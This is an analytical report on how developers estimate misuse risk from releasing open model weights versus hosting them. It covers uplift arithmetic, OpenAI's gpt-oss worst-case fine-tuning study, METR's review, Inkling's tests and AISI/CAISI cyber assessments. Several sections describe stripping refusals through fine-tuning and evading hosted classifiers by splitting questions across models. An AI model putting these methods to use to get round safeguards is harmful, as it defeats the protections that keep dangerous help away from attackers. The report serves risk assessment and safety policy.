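| Attempts × 1.5 | 1.80 | 1.67 |
| Six-month actors are 30% of the total, one-month actors 40% | 1.69 | 1.56 |
| Defenders' use of the weights cuts damage by 20% | 1.06 | 0.93 |
| One actor in five can run the model, at random | 0.38 | 0.25 |
| Only the six-month actors can run the model | 0.83 | 0.70 |

The chance of success, the number of attempts and the damage are multiplied together, so a 10% error in any of them changes the risk estimate by 10%. The developer should therefore worry most about the input that could be off by the largest percentage. To bring the uplift down to 0.3 by themselves, defenders would have to use the weights to cut the damage by about two-thirds.

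The ability to run the model has the largest effect in the table. The release would stay within the limit if fewer than about a quarter of actors, chosen at random, could run it. But those who could run it would probably be more persistent than average, because someone willing to spend six months on a project is more likely to find the hardware than someone who gives up after one month. The last two rows both assume that a fifth of actors can run the model, but the uplift is nearly three times as high when they are the most persistent fifth. A developer that relies on the model's size to limit risk would have to show who is excluded, and that they will remain excluded for as long as the weights circulate.

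### Five years instead of one

A yearly figure doesn't reflect whether the developer can reverse its decision. Over five years, the released model's uplift is 5 × 1.19 = 5.95, if the inputs stay the same and people couldn't get equivalent help from another open model.

The hosted model's uplift over the same period is 5 × 0.215 = 1.075. Suppose all its safeguards fail once and the developer takes a month to fix them. If uplift jumps to its no-safeguards level for that month, the failure adds (0.87 − 0.215) / 12, or about 0.055, for a total of about 1.13. The risk would actually rise gradually, and after the repair people would keep the progress they had already made. Following each actor through the month gives nearly the same addition, about 0.05.

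The developer's limit of 0.3 per year comes to 1.5 over five years, a total the released model would reach in about 15 months. Even if the hosted model's safeguards never worked and the developer did nothing about it, the hosted model's five-year uplift would be 4.35, still below the released model's 5.95. If better tools raised the released model's success chances by a further 10% each year, its total would be about 7.4.

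These totals assume that the developer's estimates are right. Suppose there is a one-in-ten chance that the model makes everyone's chance of success five times as high as the developer thought. If the developer hosts the model, discovers the mistake after a year and withdraws the model, the expected five-year uplift rises only from 1.13 to 1.18. If the model is released, it rises from 5.95 to 8.59, because the developer can't remove the copies after discovering the mistake. Hosting has this advantage only if the developer would notice the mistake and withdraw the model, which depends on the quality of its logs and its willingness to give up the product.

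### A published estimate without safeguards

*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025), published by the research organisation GovAI, shows how uncertain a real pre-mitigation estimate can be. The report covers individuals or very small groups who try to cause an epidemic. It considers a future AI system that can help people plan an attack and enables an additional 10% of science and engineering graduates to produce a virus as complex as influenza. Righetti estimates the inputs separately for people with different training.

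| Group | Number of people | Could do the laboratory work: without AI → with AI | Would try in a given year, per million: without AI → with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with a doctorate in laboratory biology | 150,000 | 20% → 40% | 0.3 → 0.3 |
| People with a bachelor's degree in science or engineering | 20 million | 1% → 11% | 0.03 → 0.06 |
| Others | 200 million | 0.1% → 1% | 0.01 → 0.02 |

Righetti combines these figures with the chance that someone stops the attack, the chance that an epidemic takes off, and the likely number of deaths. The annual probability of an epidemic from such an attack rises from 0.15% to about 1%. The six subject experts and five expert forecasters who reviewed the report gave somewhat lower median estimates, from 0.1% to 0.6%.

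Righetti assumes no further mitigations, so a developer wouldn't need to remove any credit for hosted safeguards from the estimate before a release. Unlike the uplift model, the estimate also allows for more attempts. In it, AI greatly increases the number of people able to try and, in the two larger groups, doubles the share who would. The 10% increase in the invented example looks modest beside this, though the comparison isn't exact. Righetti compares a world with such an AI system to one without it, whereas the 10% is the additional effect of releasing the weights.

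The 90% interval for the risk with AI runs from 0.15% to 13% a year, a more than 80-fold range, so correcting the estimate by a factor of 1.32 makes little difference. Righetti draws on past attacks, comparable events in other fields, surveys and interviews, but acknowledges that any single assessment relies heavily on subjective judgement. A developer preparing a release would probably learn more by improving these basic estimates than by refining the corrections for open weights.

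### Who can use a released model

The framework that Tse and colleagues wrote for Concordia AI and Z.ai divides potential misusers by what they can do with the weights:

- Ordinary users don't modify the model. They rely on ready-made software and on methods that other people have published.
- Skilled developers can retrain or edit a model on a single machine with public tools.
- Professional teams can retrain it fully and build agents around it.
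- Well-resourced actors have expertise, data and computing power comparable to those of a company that develops models.

An open-weight release reaches all of the groups at once. Tse and colleagues consider what any one group can do alone less important than the interaction between groups, in which the more capable ones pass modified versions of the model to the rest.

However, the categories sort people by their skill with AI and ignore their knowledge of biology. A trained virologist who can only use a chat program counts as an ordinary user. Once somebody publishes a modified copy of the model that is easy to run, that virologist may be more dangerous than a professional AI team that knows no biology.

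*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* avoids this problem by rating six attributes separately: technical skill with AI, knowledge of the harmful field, organisation, equipment, money and time. The virologist rates low on the first and high on the second. Most attributes have five levels, with observable criteria. For example, the levels for money run from under $1,000 to over $10 million, and those for time from under a day to more than six months.

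This precision is useful because a success curve applies to a particular kind of person. Clymer and colleagues specify a novice with little or no relevant experience, less than $30,000, and at least two weeks to spend. A developer has to estimate a new curve for the virologist, because multiplying the novice's curve by 1.2 won't produce it.

The taxonomy's author also surveyed the published safety policies of 12 developers. Some policies refer to "low-skilled" or "well-resourced" actors without defining them, and some don't describe an attacker. One of the more specific policies, from the company Magic, describes someone with the ability of a talented computer science undergraduate who spends three months and $1 million on computing. Major developers of open-weight models, including DeepSeek and MiniMax, have largely published no such descriptions. Outsiders may therefore not know whose chance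 of success a risk estimate describes, even for models that anyone can download.

### Does a lower threshold count the same correction twice?

Tse and colleagues recommend an overall judgement of risk rather than a formula. It considers the deployment environment, the people who might cause harm, the model's dangerous capabilities, and society's resilience. A release crosses the threshold when the first three together create more risk than society can absorb. Whether the same model is acceptable could therefore change over time, depending on how well prepared society is.

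They also argue that an open-weight model should count as dangerous at a lower level of capability than a hosted one. Hosted safeguards reduce the risk, so a hosted model can be more capable before it becomes too dangerous. Releasing the weights removes that protection and lets more people modify the model.

The first of these reasons is the same as the loss of the risk-reduction credit, as the invented example shows. In that example, the safeguards reduce the uplift from 0.87 to 0.215, or about a quarter of its original value. If they always left the same share, a hosted model could have an uplift of up to 1.21 without safeguards and still stay within the limit of 0.3. For an open-weight model with no other corrections, the threshold for uplift without safeguards would be 0.3. If release also raised success chances by 20% and attempts by 10%, that threshold would fall to about 0.20.

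A developer can therefore correct either the risk estimate or the threshold. It can estimate the risk after release and compare it with the original limit of 0.3, or compare the simpler pre-mitigation uplift with the lowered threshold of 0.20. The example model fails both tests, with a post-release risk of 1.19 and a pre-mitigation uplift of 0.87.

Mixing the two methods counts the corrections twice. For example, a weaker model might have an uplift of 0.15 without safeguards. After release, its uplift is (0.15 + 0.13) × 1.32 − 0.13, or about 0.24. The model passes both tests, because the corrected figure of 0.24 is below the original threshold of 0.3 and the uncorrected figure of 0.15 is below the lowered threshold of 0.20. But if the developer compared the corrected figure with the lowered threshold, it would wrongly reject the release.

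A developer using the framework could easily count the effect of fine-tuning twice. Tse and colleagues say that assessors should judge an open-weight model by the most that a well-resourced actor could get out of it through fine-tuning. They also say that the model should cross the threshold at a lower capability, but here they mean its capability as released. A developer might measure the capability of the fine-tuned model and then apply the lowered threshold, which already allows for fine-tuning. Developers can avoid this only by keeping the two measures apart.

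A developer can still have other legitimate reasons to lower the threshold. If the risk estimate holds the number of attempts fixed, a lower threshold can account for additional people misusing the model. A developer might also want a larger safety margin because it can't reverse the release. It could instead include that irreversibility in the estimate, as in the example with a one-in-ten chance of a serious mistake. Either approach works if the developer states what the margin covers and doesn't count the same thing again elsewhere.

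The formula makes double counting easier to spot because each correction has its own place in it. But a developer that has only capability scores, and no credible figures for attempts or damage, can't calculate the uplift. Lowering the capability threshold is then a reasonable way to remove the credit, though the size of the reduction is a judgement, and Tse and colleagues don't give a number for it.

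With either method, developers need evaluations suited to open-weight release, and these are rare. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez et al., 2026) finds that existing practices, largely designed for closed models, don't account for the distinct risks of open weights. It reviews 37 open-weight model families released between the start of 2025 and April 2026. Only one family met all four of the criteria labelled PE1 to PE4, and most met none.

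## How do developers test what a model can do without its safeguards?

To estimate p_pre, the pre-mitigation success curve, a developer has to modify the model as an attacker would and test the result, because refusals hide what the model can do. OpenAI did this in 2025 for its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b. One of its tests requires long written answers about how someone might create a biological threat, and experts score about 20%. The released model scored about zero because it refused to answer. OpenAI then trained a copy to comply and to do well at biology, and that copy scored higher than the experts.

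### Three versions of one model

| Version | What the developer changes | Question the test answers | What the result leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| As released | Nothing | How does the model respond to people who use it unmodified? | Anyone who removes the refusals |
| Helpful-only | Trains the model to comply with all requests | What can the model already do once it stops refusing? | Abilities that further training or tools could add |
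| Fine-tuned for maximum dangerous capability | Also trains the model in the harmful field and gives it tools | How much could a skilled, well-funded attacker get out of it? | Methods and tools that don't exist yet |

The gap between the first two results shows how much of the protection comes from refusals, which a developer can't count on after release. The gap between the last two shows how far additional training can raise the success curve. In the previous section's invented example, the correction for this training was part of the factor of 1.2. A developer that stops testing at the helpful-only version has to guess that correction.

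Wallace, Watkins and colleagues note in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) that developers of recent open-weight models had estimated possible harm by reporting how often the model refused unsafe prompts. A refusal rate helps predict what happens when people use the model unmodified, but two models that both refuse 99% of harmful requests may contain very different amounts of information about pathogens. A low refusal rate doesn't prove that a model is dangerous, since a weak model can comply with every request and still give useless answers.

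### Why the gap grows with model size

The Safety Gap Toolkit, free software from FAR.AI, measures knowledge and refusals separately. Dombrowski and colleagues multiply two scores to get what they call effective dangerous capability:

effective dangerous capability = accuracy × compliance rate

Accuracy is measured on nearly 4,000 multiple-choice questions that are harmless in themselves but cover knowledge related to biological, chemical and cyber weapons. The toolkit counts the letter the model gives the highest probability as its answer, so a refusal can't lower the score. The compliance rate is measured on 1,111 openly harmful questions, and a second AI model judges whether each reply complied.

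In the Llama 3 family, accuracy on the biology questions rose from about 55% for the smallest model (1 billion parameters) to about 85% for the largest (405 billion). Removing the safeguards hardly changed accuracy, but it raised compliance from typically below 5% in the original models to as much as 95% in the modified ones.

Suppose, for illustration, that every model complies with 5% of harmful requests with safeguards and 95% without them. The smallest model's score then rises from 0.03 to 0.52, and the largest model's from 0.04 to 0.81. With safeguards, the two look about equally harmless. The increase is larger for the larger model because it knows more, and its refusals had hidden that knowledge.

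The trend is more informative than the scores themselves, because a model that guessed at random among four answers would be right 25% of the time and, at 95% compliance, would score 0.24. Dombrowski and colleagues also point out that a model may answer dangerous questions less accurately than harmless ones, in which case their measure overstates the danger. They studied only two model families, both now old, and neither had safeguards designed to resist removal.

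The method used to remove the safeguards also affects the test results. One method lowered the quality of answers to harmless trivia questions by 10 to 30 percentage points, with smaller losses in larger models, while another left quality almost unchanged. A developer that uses a crude method could therefore damage the model and underestimate how capable it would be for an attacker.

### OpenAI's test of gpt-oss

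The study by Wallace and colleagues is the first precedent for testing an open-weight release in this way. They tested whether an attacker could raise gpt-oss-120b to "High" capability in biology or cybersecurity. High is a level in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks. In biology, it means a model can give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The framework also tracks AI self-improvement, but they left it out because the model was far from High and they didn't expect a little more training to change that.

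They assumed an attacker with technical expertise, good training infrastructure, access to specialised data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars. This attacker could do a lot of further training but couldn't build a comparable model from scratch.

OpenAI trained its test versions with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for the outputs its trainers want. Rewarding compliance with unsafe prompts brought refusals close to 0% while preserving the model's scores on general science questions. For biology, OpenAI also trained the model on specialised data and on using a web browser. For cybersecurity, it used 264 capture-the-flag challenges, exercises in which the player attacks a deliberately vulnerable program to find hidden text. OpenAI didn't release any of these versions.

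In biology, OpenAI compared gpt-oss with three open-weight models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking) and a helpful-only version of its hosted model o3, which stood in for what someone might get from a hosted model by evading its safeguards. In cybersecurity, OpenAI compared gpt-oss only with the ordinary version of o3, which refused just 0.7% of the time.

The table shows how the fine-tuned versions performed. The result for professional cyber challenges comes from the model card, the technical description OpenAI published with the release.

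| Test | Expert baseline | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against experts | Against o3 | Against the other open models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long written questions on biological threats | About 20% | Above | Below | No clear difference |
| Practical knowledge that is hard to find in print | 80% | Below | One point above | Similar to Kimi K2 |
| Errors in published laboratory protocols (ProtocolQA) | 54% | Below | Below | Slightly above DeepSeek R1-0528 |
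| Errors in unpublished protocols (TroubleshootingBench) | 36.4% | Below | Below | Clearly above |
| Professional capture-the-flag challenges | None | – | 3 points below | No comparison |
| Attacks on simulated networks, without hints | None | – | Both 0% | No comparison |

OpenAI tested a near-final version of the model for the paper, so some results differ from those in the model card. In the card, for example, o3 is ahead on practical knowledge as well.

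SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies risks from biotechnology, tested the fine-tuned model on four more sets of biology questions. On average, it scored about the same as o3 and 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1-0528 with a browser. SecureBio also tested the model on longer tasks and by hand, and found it less reliable and less thorough than o3 overall.

Further training helped much more in biology than in cybersecurity. Most of the biology improvement came from ending refusals and from the browser, and neither helped with the cyber tests. The original gpt-oss never refused those tests, and the fine-tuned cyber model didn't try to browse in 74% of cases and found information that helped it progress in only 4%. It mostly failed for general reasons, such as wasting time on slow commands, mishandling tools and giving up on promising approaches too soon.

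An attacker can also simply try again. Wallace and colleagues estimated how much this would help with a formula for the chance of solving a challenge within k attempts:

1 − (1 − p)^(k^α)

Here p is the chance of success on one attempt, and α measures how independent the attempts are, with 1 meaning fully independent and lower values meaning that the model tends to repeat its mistakes. For example, if p were 10%, an attacker would need 14 attempts for a 75% chance of success when α is 1, but 174 when α is 0.5. For gpt-oss, the estimate was 367 attempts for a 75% chance of success on the professional challenges. Wallace and colleagues think 367 attempts might be practical for someone searching open-source code for flaws in private, but would probably deter someone trying to stay hidden on a live system.

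### The two conclusions

OpenAI concluded that even the fine-tuned model was below High in both domains. On average it scored lower than o3, which OpenAI had already judged to be below High. The margin in biology may have been small, because by July 2025 OpenAI was treating another of its hosted models, ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology.

The second conclusion was that releasing gpt-oss would add little to what people could already do with open models. On most of the biology tests, at least one existing open model scored close to the fine-tuned gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues didn't fine-tune the competing models for harm, so they underestimated what an attacker could get from those models. The advantage of gpt-oss is therefore probably smaller than the scores suggest, which supports the conclusion. The comparison doesn't show whether being no worse than existing open models is a good enough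 standard.

These findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the model. The version of *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* for the 2026 ICLR conference concludes that the net new harm from the release is limited. The tests alone don't establish this, because they measured capability, which is only one input to an estimate of harm.

### METR's review of the method

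OpenAI asked three outside reviewers to examine its method: SecureBio, the researcher Daniel Kang, and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR (2025) describes its task as deliberately narrow. It could recommend additional tests or better ways to bring out dangerous capabilities, as long as OpenAI could carry them out within 14 business days. METR didn't assess the model's capabilities as a whole or judge whether OpenAI should release the weights. The first results METR saw came from an earlier experiment on a different model, o4-mini.

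METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as highly urgent:

- **Check ProtocolQA more thoroughly.** An earlier version had overestimated performance, and OpenAI retested all the models on a corrected one.
- **Train on data more like ProtocolQA.** OpenAI added laboratory protocols with deliberate errors.
- **Show how results change with more computing power at the time of use.** OpenAI added plots of this.
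- **State what resources the attacker has.** OpenAI described its assumptions in the paper.
- **Separate refusals from lack of ability.** OpenAI reported results for a version that it had trained only to stop refusing.
- **Publish clear criteria for High capability.** OpenAI explained why it used ProtocolQA but didn't publish the criteria.

METR considers the first five done and the last only partly addressed. ProtocolQA received so much attention because it was the only one of OpenAI's four biology tests on which o3 had not already beaten the expert baseline. A small error on that test could have affected whether a model counted as High. OpenAI made the evidence less dependent on a single test by adding TroubleshootingBench, which uses protocols that nobody had put online, and o3 scored below the expert baseline there too.

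The missing criteria weaken OpenAI's first conclusion. OpenAI told METR that it had set internal thresholds for biology in advance, but it didn't share them or explain how it chose them. Outsiders can see that the fine-tuned model scored below o3 on most tests, but they can't check how much higher it would have had to score to count as High.

OpenAI says it acted on 11 of the three reviewers' 22 recommendations, including nine of the 12 they considered highly urgent. It declined to rerun every test with software that generates several candidate answers and picks the best, because it expected little gain. It also declined to drop ProtocolQA from its thresholds and to run one further comparison of refusals in open and closed models.

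The review improved the study, though METR wasn't fully independent. It worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve its account before publication. METR says that this didn't change its conclusions, but that OpenAI asked it to remove a reference to differences between the draft paper and the published one.

### The tests of Inkling

The AI company Thinking Machines released two open-weight models, Inkling and Inkling-Small, in 2026. Neither was among the most capable models available, so the company mainly asked whether releasing them would add material risk beyond that posed by existing open models. The company's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* describes three kinds of test.

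The internal tests covered weapons and cyber capabilities, a broad range of harmful requests, and harmful content in text, images and audio across 17 languages. The company tested whether the models had dangerous knowledge and whether they could use it in realistic settings. The results were similar to those of other open-weight models.

Four outside organisations had early access to the model. FAR.AI tested capabilities related to cyberattacks and to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Scale AI looked for violations of the company's rules for the model, Handshake AI tested conversations with vulnerable users, and Apollo Research looked for behaviour such as scheming and sabotage. Compared with existing open models, they found no capabilities that would meaningfully increase real-world risk and, in tests of safeguards, no meaningful weakness.

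Thinking Machines also trained helpful-only variants and repeated its weapons and cyber tests on them. The variants gave no new uplift and remained comparable to existing open models, so the company concluded that releasing the model was unlikely to add material risk.

Thinking Machines calls this a study of worst-case capabilities, but it describes training the variants to comply and doesn't mention training them to become better at biology or hacking. As described, the study tests what the models can do once they stop refusing, but not how much capability an attacker could add. The test is still informative, because ending refusals accounted for much of the biology improvement in OpenAI's study. But Thinking Machines publishes no scores, and readers can't tell how close the variants came to the best open models or how the company decided what counted as material.

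### How far open models have moved since gpt-oss

The low cyber scores in OpenAI's study no longer indicate what open-weight models can do. In 2025, neither gpt-oss nor o3 could complete an attack on any of five simulated networks without help. In July 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3 completed a 32-step attack on a different simulated company network in one of ten attempts. The result comes from *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint evaluation by UK AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The evaluators estimate that a human expert would need about 20 hours for the same attack.

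These two results don't give a rate of progress because the networks were different. The 2026 network also had no active defenders, and its designers had deliberately included a way in. But UK AISI and CAISI conclude that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended company systems on its own if someone directs it to and gives it initial access.

Kimi K3 remained well behind the best closed models. It completed 17 of the 32 steps of the network attack on average, while the most capable American models completed 28.5. In a separate test on 41 known flaws in a browser component, it never managed to run arbitrary code, which the most capable models did for 20 flaws on average. An earlier open-weight model, Z.ai's GLM-5.2, completed 11 steps of the network attack on average. According to UK AISI results quoted in Import AI (2026), GLM-5.2 got as far on this network as Claude Opus 4.5, a closed model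 less than seven months older, while DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5.

These institutes tested the capabilities of the models as their developers released them. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) states that CAISI tested no version with the built-in safeguards removed. The joint assessment of Kimi K3 doesn't report such a test either. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own servers, so its results describe the model that any downloader gets before modifying it.

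For cyber misuse, the missing test may matter less than it seems. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests, but it refused none of the ten tasks that involved developing a working exploit. Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting such work either. The capability tests therefore already show much of what these models can do without refusals, though not what specialised training might add.

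The missing test matters more for biology, where CAISI measured how often GLM-5.2 answered sensitive questions and how much relevant detail it gave, but not whether the answers were correct. GLM-5.2 answered more of these questions than the American models in the comparison and fewer than the other Chinese models. Better refusal training could lower that rate without making the model any less useful to someone who removes the refusals. To estimate the risk of the released weights, evaluators would need to measure the accuracy of a helpful-only version, and preferably also of one with further training in biology.

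CAISI also tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks in cybersecurity, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics, and found it about eight months behind the leading American models. That lag helps predict when open models will reach a given level of general ability, but it doesn't measure how much V4 Pro would help with a biological weapon, before or after an attacker modifies it.

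### What a test before release can miss

In 2025, OpenAI tried to overestimate what attackers could do. It fine-tuned a model with its most effective training methods, and some of its biology data took more expertise to assemble than a novice would have. The resulting model was probably better than anything most attackers could have made alone. But one capable team can publish its version for everyone else to use, so the estimate has to hold for the best team likely to try.

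That team might do better than OpenAI did. Wallace and colleagues say their training data was fairly small and didn't cover every relevant skill. For example, the cyber data contained no real flaws unknown to the software's makers. They used simple software around the model, although other researchers had obtained better results by dividing work among several agents. They also didn't restore the biological texts that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data, and an attacker might gain something by doing so.

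People other than the attacker OpenAI imagined could also improve the model. METR notes that the assumptions exclude a biology start-up that retrains gpt-oss extensively for its own research and publishes the result. The start-up could give others a more dangerous model than the one OpenAI tested, even if it intended no harm.

Even when testers push a model as far as they can, it may do better or worse in a real project than on a test. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* lists three main methods for testing misuse: automated tests, attempts by experts to bring out dangerous behaviour, and uplift trials. The gpt-oss study relied mainly on automated tests. Such tests can include tasks relevant to laboratory work, such as finding an error in a written protocol, but Active Site's trial showed that models with high test scores can give novices little practical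 help.

Chance can also distort the results of small tests. OpenAI scored models and experts on only 52 of TroubleshootingBench's 156 questions, one for each protocol. If a model's true success rate is 30% and it answers each question once, its score will fall between roughly 18% and 42% in 95% of such tests, so it could easily exceed the 36.4% threshold by chance. Repeating the questions reduces the effect of randomness in the model's answers, but not the uncertainty from having so few questions.

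A test before release also can't include tools that don't exist yet. Better software around the model might reduce many of the cyber failures that Wallace and colleagues saw, such as poor time management and mishandled tools, without changing the weights. Retesting gpt-oss with newer tools could help defenders prepare, but the results would come too late to change the decision to release it.

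## How much do hosted safeguards matter if other open models are as capable?

OpenAI and Thinking Machines both supported their decisions to publish weights by comparing the new model with open models that people could already download. The same comparison matters for models that stay hosted, because even an accurate classifier prevents little harm if the people it blocks can get nearly the same help from a downloaded model.

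Both arguments depend on marginal risk, the harm a release adds beyond what is already possible. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) defines it as how much open models increase the risk of intentional misuse beyond closed models or older technologies such as web search. The paper examines seven kinds of misuse, including cyberattacks and biological weapons, and finds that most past studies didn't assess marginal risk clearly.

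*Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) summarises their method in six steps. An assessor specifies the threat, estimates the existing risk without open models, examines existing defences, presents evidence of the marginal risk, considers how hard it would be to defend against, and states the assumptions and uncertainties. The baseline in the second step excludes open models, whereas OpenAI and Thinking Machines used one that includes the open models already published. In the invented example, the choice of baseline changes the result almost threefold.

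### One release, three baselines

After release, the example model has a yearly risk of 1.32. Suppose someone has already published another model, and the yearly risk with that model available is 0.9.

| Baseline | Risk per year without the release | What the release adds |
|---|---|---|
| No AI model | 0.13 | 1.19 |
| The same model, hosted with working safeguards, and no comparable open model | 0.345 | 0.975 |
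| The existing open model | 0.9 | 0.42 |

The figure of 1.19 is the model's total effect, and 0.975 is the effect of publishing the model instead of hosting it when nobody else has published a similar model. A developer deciding today can't undo other companies' releases, so 0.42 is the best estimate of what its own decision would change.

Even an uplift of 0.42 is above the developer's limit of 0.3. The release would pass only if the existing open model already gave a risk of at least 1.02. But the developer chose the 0.3 limit for uplift over no model, which allowed a total risk of up to 0.43. Measured from the existing open model, the same limit allows a total of 1.2. A developer that changes its baseline without reconsidering its limit therefore accepts much more risk.

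The developer also has to estimate the 0.9 as carefully as the 1.32. That means removing the other model's refusals and training it for harm, which OpenAI didn't do with the competitors in its gpt-oss study. Similar test scores aren't enough, because a new model may be easier to use or run. Thinking Machines calls a finding that a model doesn't advance dangerous capabilities "important but not sufficient". It says it also considered whether Inkling's accessibility, customisability, or handling of images and audio would make harmful capabilities easier to use.

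### What the hosted model's safeguards are still worth

With no comparable open model, the hosted model's safeguards reduced the yearly risk from 1.0 to 0.345, a credit of 0.655. Once the other model is available, people whom the safeguards block can use it instead, and the risk can't fall below 0.9. The safeguards therefore remove at most 0.10:

credit ≤ R_pre − R_open = 1.0 − 0.9 = 0.10

Hosted safeguards may remove less risk when an open model is also available, because someone can ask the hosted model the questions it will answer and the open model the rest. Trajectory Labs did something similar when it used a less capable model for the critical steps of an exploit.

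However, this limit applies only if everyone can use the open model. Moonshot recommends at least 64 accelerators, the specialised chips that run AI models, for its open-weight Kimi K3, as Commey (2026) notes in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*. Suppose 0.9 is the risk if everyone can run the existing open model, but only a random half of the actors can. The other half still face the hosted model's safeguards, so the total risk is half of 0.9 plus half of 0.345, or about 0.62. The credit is then 0.38. Hosting services and smaller versions of the open model would reduce that credit by letting more actors use it.

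If everyone can use the open model, the developer could switch off all its safeguards and add only 0.10 to the risk, well under its limit. Marginal risk can therefore justify weaker safeguards on hosted models, as well as open releases. But the small increase would be a poor reason to remove safeguards if many hosts reasoned the same way, or if the hosted model were much stronger than the open one in an area the estimate missed.

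The credit for safeguards can also disappear without any action by the developer. If a competitor releases an equally capable open model, the effect is much the same as a universal jailbreak of the hosted model, except that the developer can't patch it, and restricting access would only send more people to the competitor's model.

### How far open models trail

How long a risk assessment can credit hosted safeguards depends on how soon an open model matches the hosted one. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had lagged the best closed ones by four months on average since January. It measures general ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks. The average gap on the index was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

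For each day from 1 January to 28 May, Epoch took the best open model and looked for the most recent date when the leading closed model was not significantly better. It resampled the benchmark scores many times and counted the open model as having caught up if it scored higher in at least 5% of the samples. This test is lenient, and the average lag grew to six months when Epoch instead required the open model's estimated score to be higher than the closed model's.

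Other estimates cover particular models or skills:

| Evaluator | Models and skill | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Best open models, general ability | 4 months, or 6 by the stricter test |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, general ability | About 6 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, cyber | About 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, short cyber tasks | 4 and 5 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, attacks on simulated networks | Just under 7 months |
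| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3, cyber | 6–7 months |

The October figure comes from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. CAISI matched GLM-5.2 with closed models released in December 2025 and February 2026. These evaluators used different tests, so the table doesn't show a trend. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that the gap between open and closed models on cyber tasks narrowed from 6–10 months in 2025 to 4–7 months. Epoch found that the gap in general ability widened slightly, from an average of three months between January 2023 and October 2025 to four months in 2026.

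Epoch gives two reasons why its estimate may be too low. Open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, perhaps because their developers optimise more heavily for public ones. Closed-model companies also don't always release their most capable models, so the index leaves some of them out.

However, open models can be cheaper to use. AISI estimates that a long attack on a simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Someone could make about 70 attempts with V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus, which would partly compensate for using a weaker model.

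All of these figures measure how long ago closed models had the abilities that open models have now. Today's closed models may stay ahead for a longer or shorter time. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in cyber capability AISI had seen. AISI warns that its 4–7 month figure doesn't predict whether future open models will repeat those jumps.

The lag also depends on when companies publish their weights. Z.ai delayed the release of GLM-5.3's weights to complete safety work, as Abdullahi reports in *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights only eleven days after the hosted version became available. A company that keeps its own weights private has no control over these decisions. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out that one company can publish,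 with minimal evaluation, a model that another would consider too dangerous to release openly.

There is hardly any evidence about the lag in biology. The Next Web reports that SaferAI found GLM-5.2 a few months behind on a set of cyber and biology tasks. In April 2026, SecureBio compared early versions of GPT-5.5 with leading closed and open models on tests of biological knowledge. It found them at or near the top, scoring above all the human experts, but didn't give a lag in months. Developers can't use the cyber figures instead, because AISI says its results don't support inferences about other capabilities.

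### How long the credit lasts

Suppose the hosted model has no serious open competitor at launch, and an equally capable open model appears after four months. The safeguards' credit of 0.655 per year then lasts a third of a year, so they prevent 0.22 in total. With a lag of seven months, they prevent 0.38. Counting the full credit for five years in a safety case would give 3.28, and the safeguards would achieve only 7 to 12% of that.

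The credit would probably shrink gradually. If the risk from open models were 0.345 at launch and rose steadily to 1.0 over the lag, the safeguards would prevent only half as much, between 0.11 and 0.19. But harm wouldn't jump as soon as an equally capable open model appeared, because people would still need months to finish an attempt.

A company that keeps launching stronger hosted models gets new credit each time, but only for capabilities that the best open model lacks. By then, most of the credit for its older models is gone. A safety case should therefore set an expiry date for its credit, or at least a point when the developer has to compare the model with open alternatives again.

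### Is a few months' delay worth having?

Some researchers doubt that the choice between hosting and publishing matters much for misuse. Sayash Kapoor, a lead author of the marginal risk paper, and Arvind Narayanan made this case in 2024 in *AI safety is not a model property*, published in AI as Normal Technology. They argue that a model usually can't distinguish harmful use from harmless use, because the difference depends on context. A phishing email may be an ordinary message about a deadline, with the harm in the page it links to, so a model that refused to write such messages would have to refuse most emails.

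They conclude that the main defences against misuse must be outside the model, at the places where attackers use its output. Email scanners, for example, stop phishing whether a person or an AI wrote the message. If such defences prevent most misuse, open and closed releases may differ little in safety.

The argument is strong against refusals and filters that judge one message at a time, but weaker against account monitoring, which Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge may be an advantage of closed models. They said in 2024 that reliable evidence about such monitoring was lacking. Anthropic's cases have since provided some, but don't show how much misuse went undetected.

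Narayanan and Kapoor also judged the marginal risk of open models to be low for finding software vulnerabilities and substantial for non-consensual intimate images. The judgement about software needs revisiting, because Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 had turned published Firefox security fixes into working exploits before users received the update, for six releases and at roughly $1,000 each. Closed models may be able to do this too, so the result doesn't measure the marginal risk. It does show that open models now have abilities that hardly existed when they wrote their essay.

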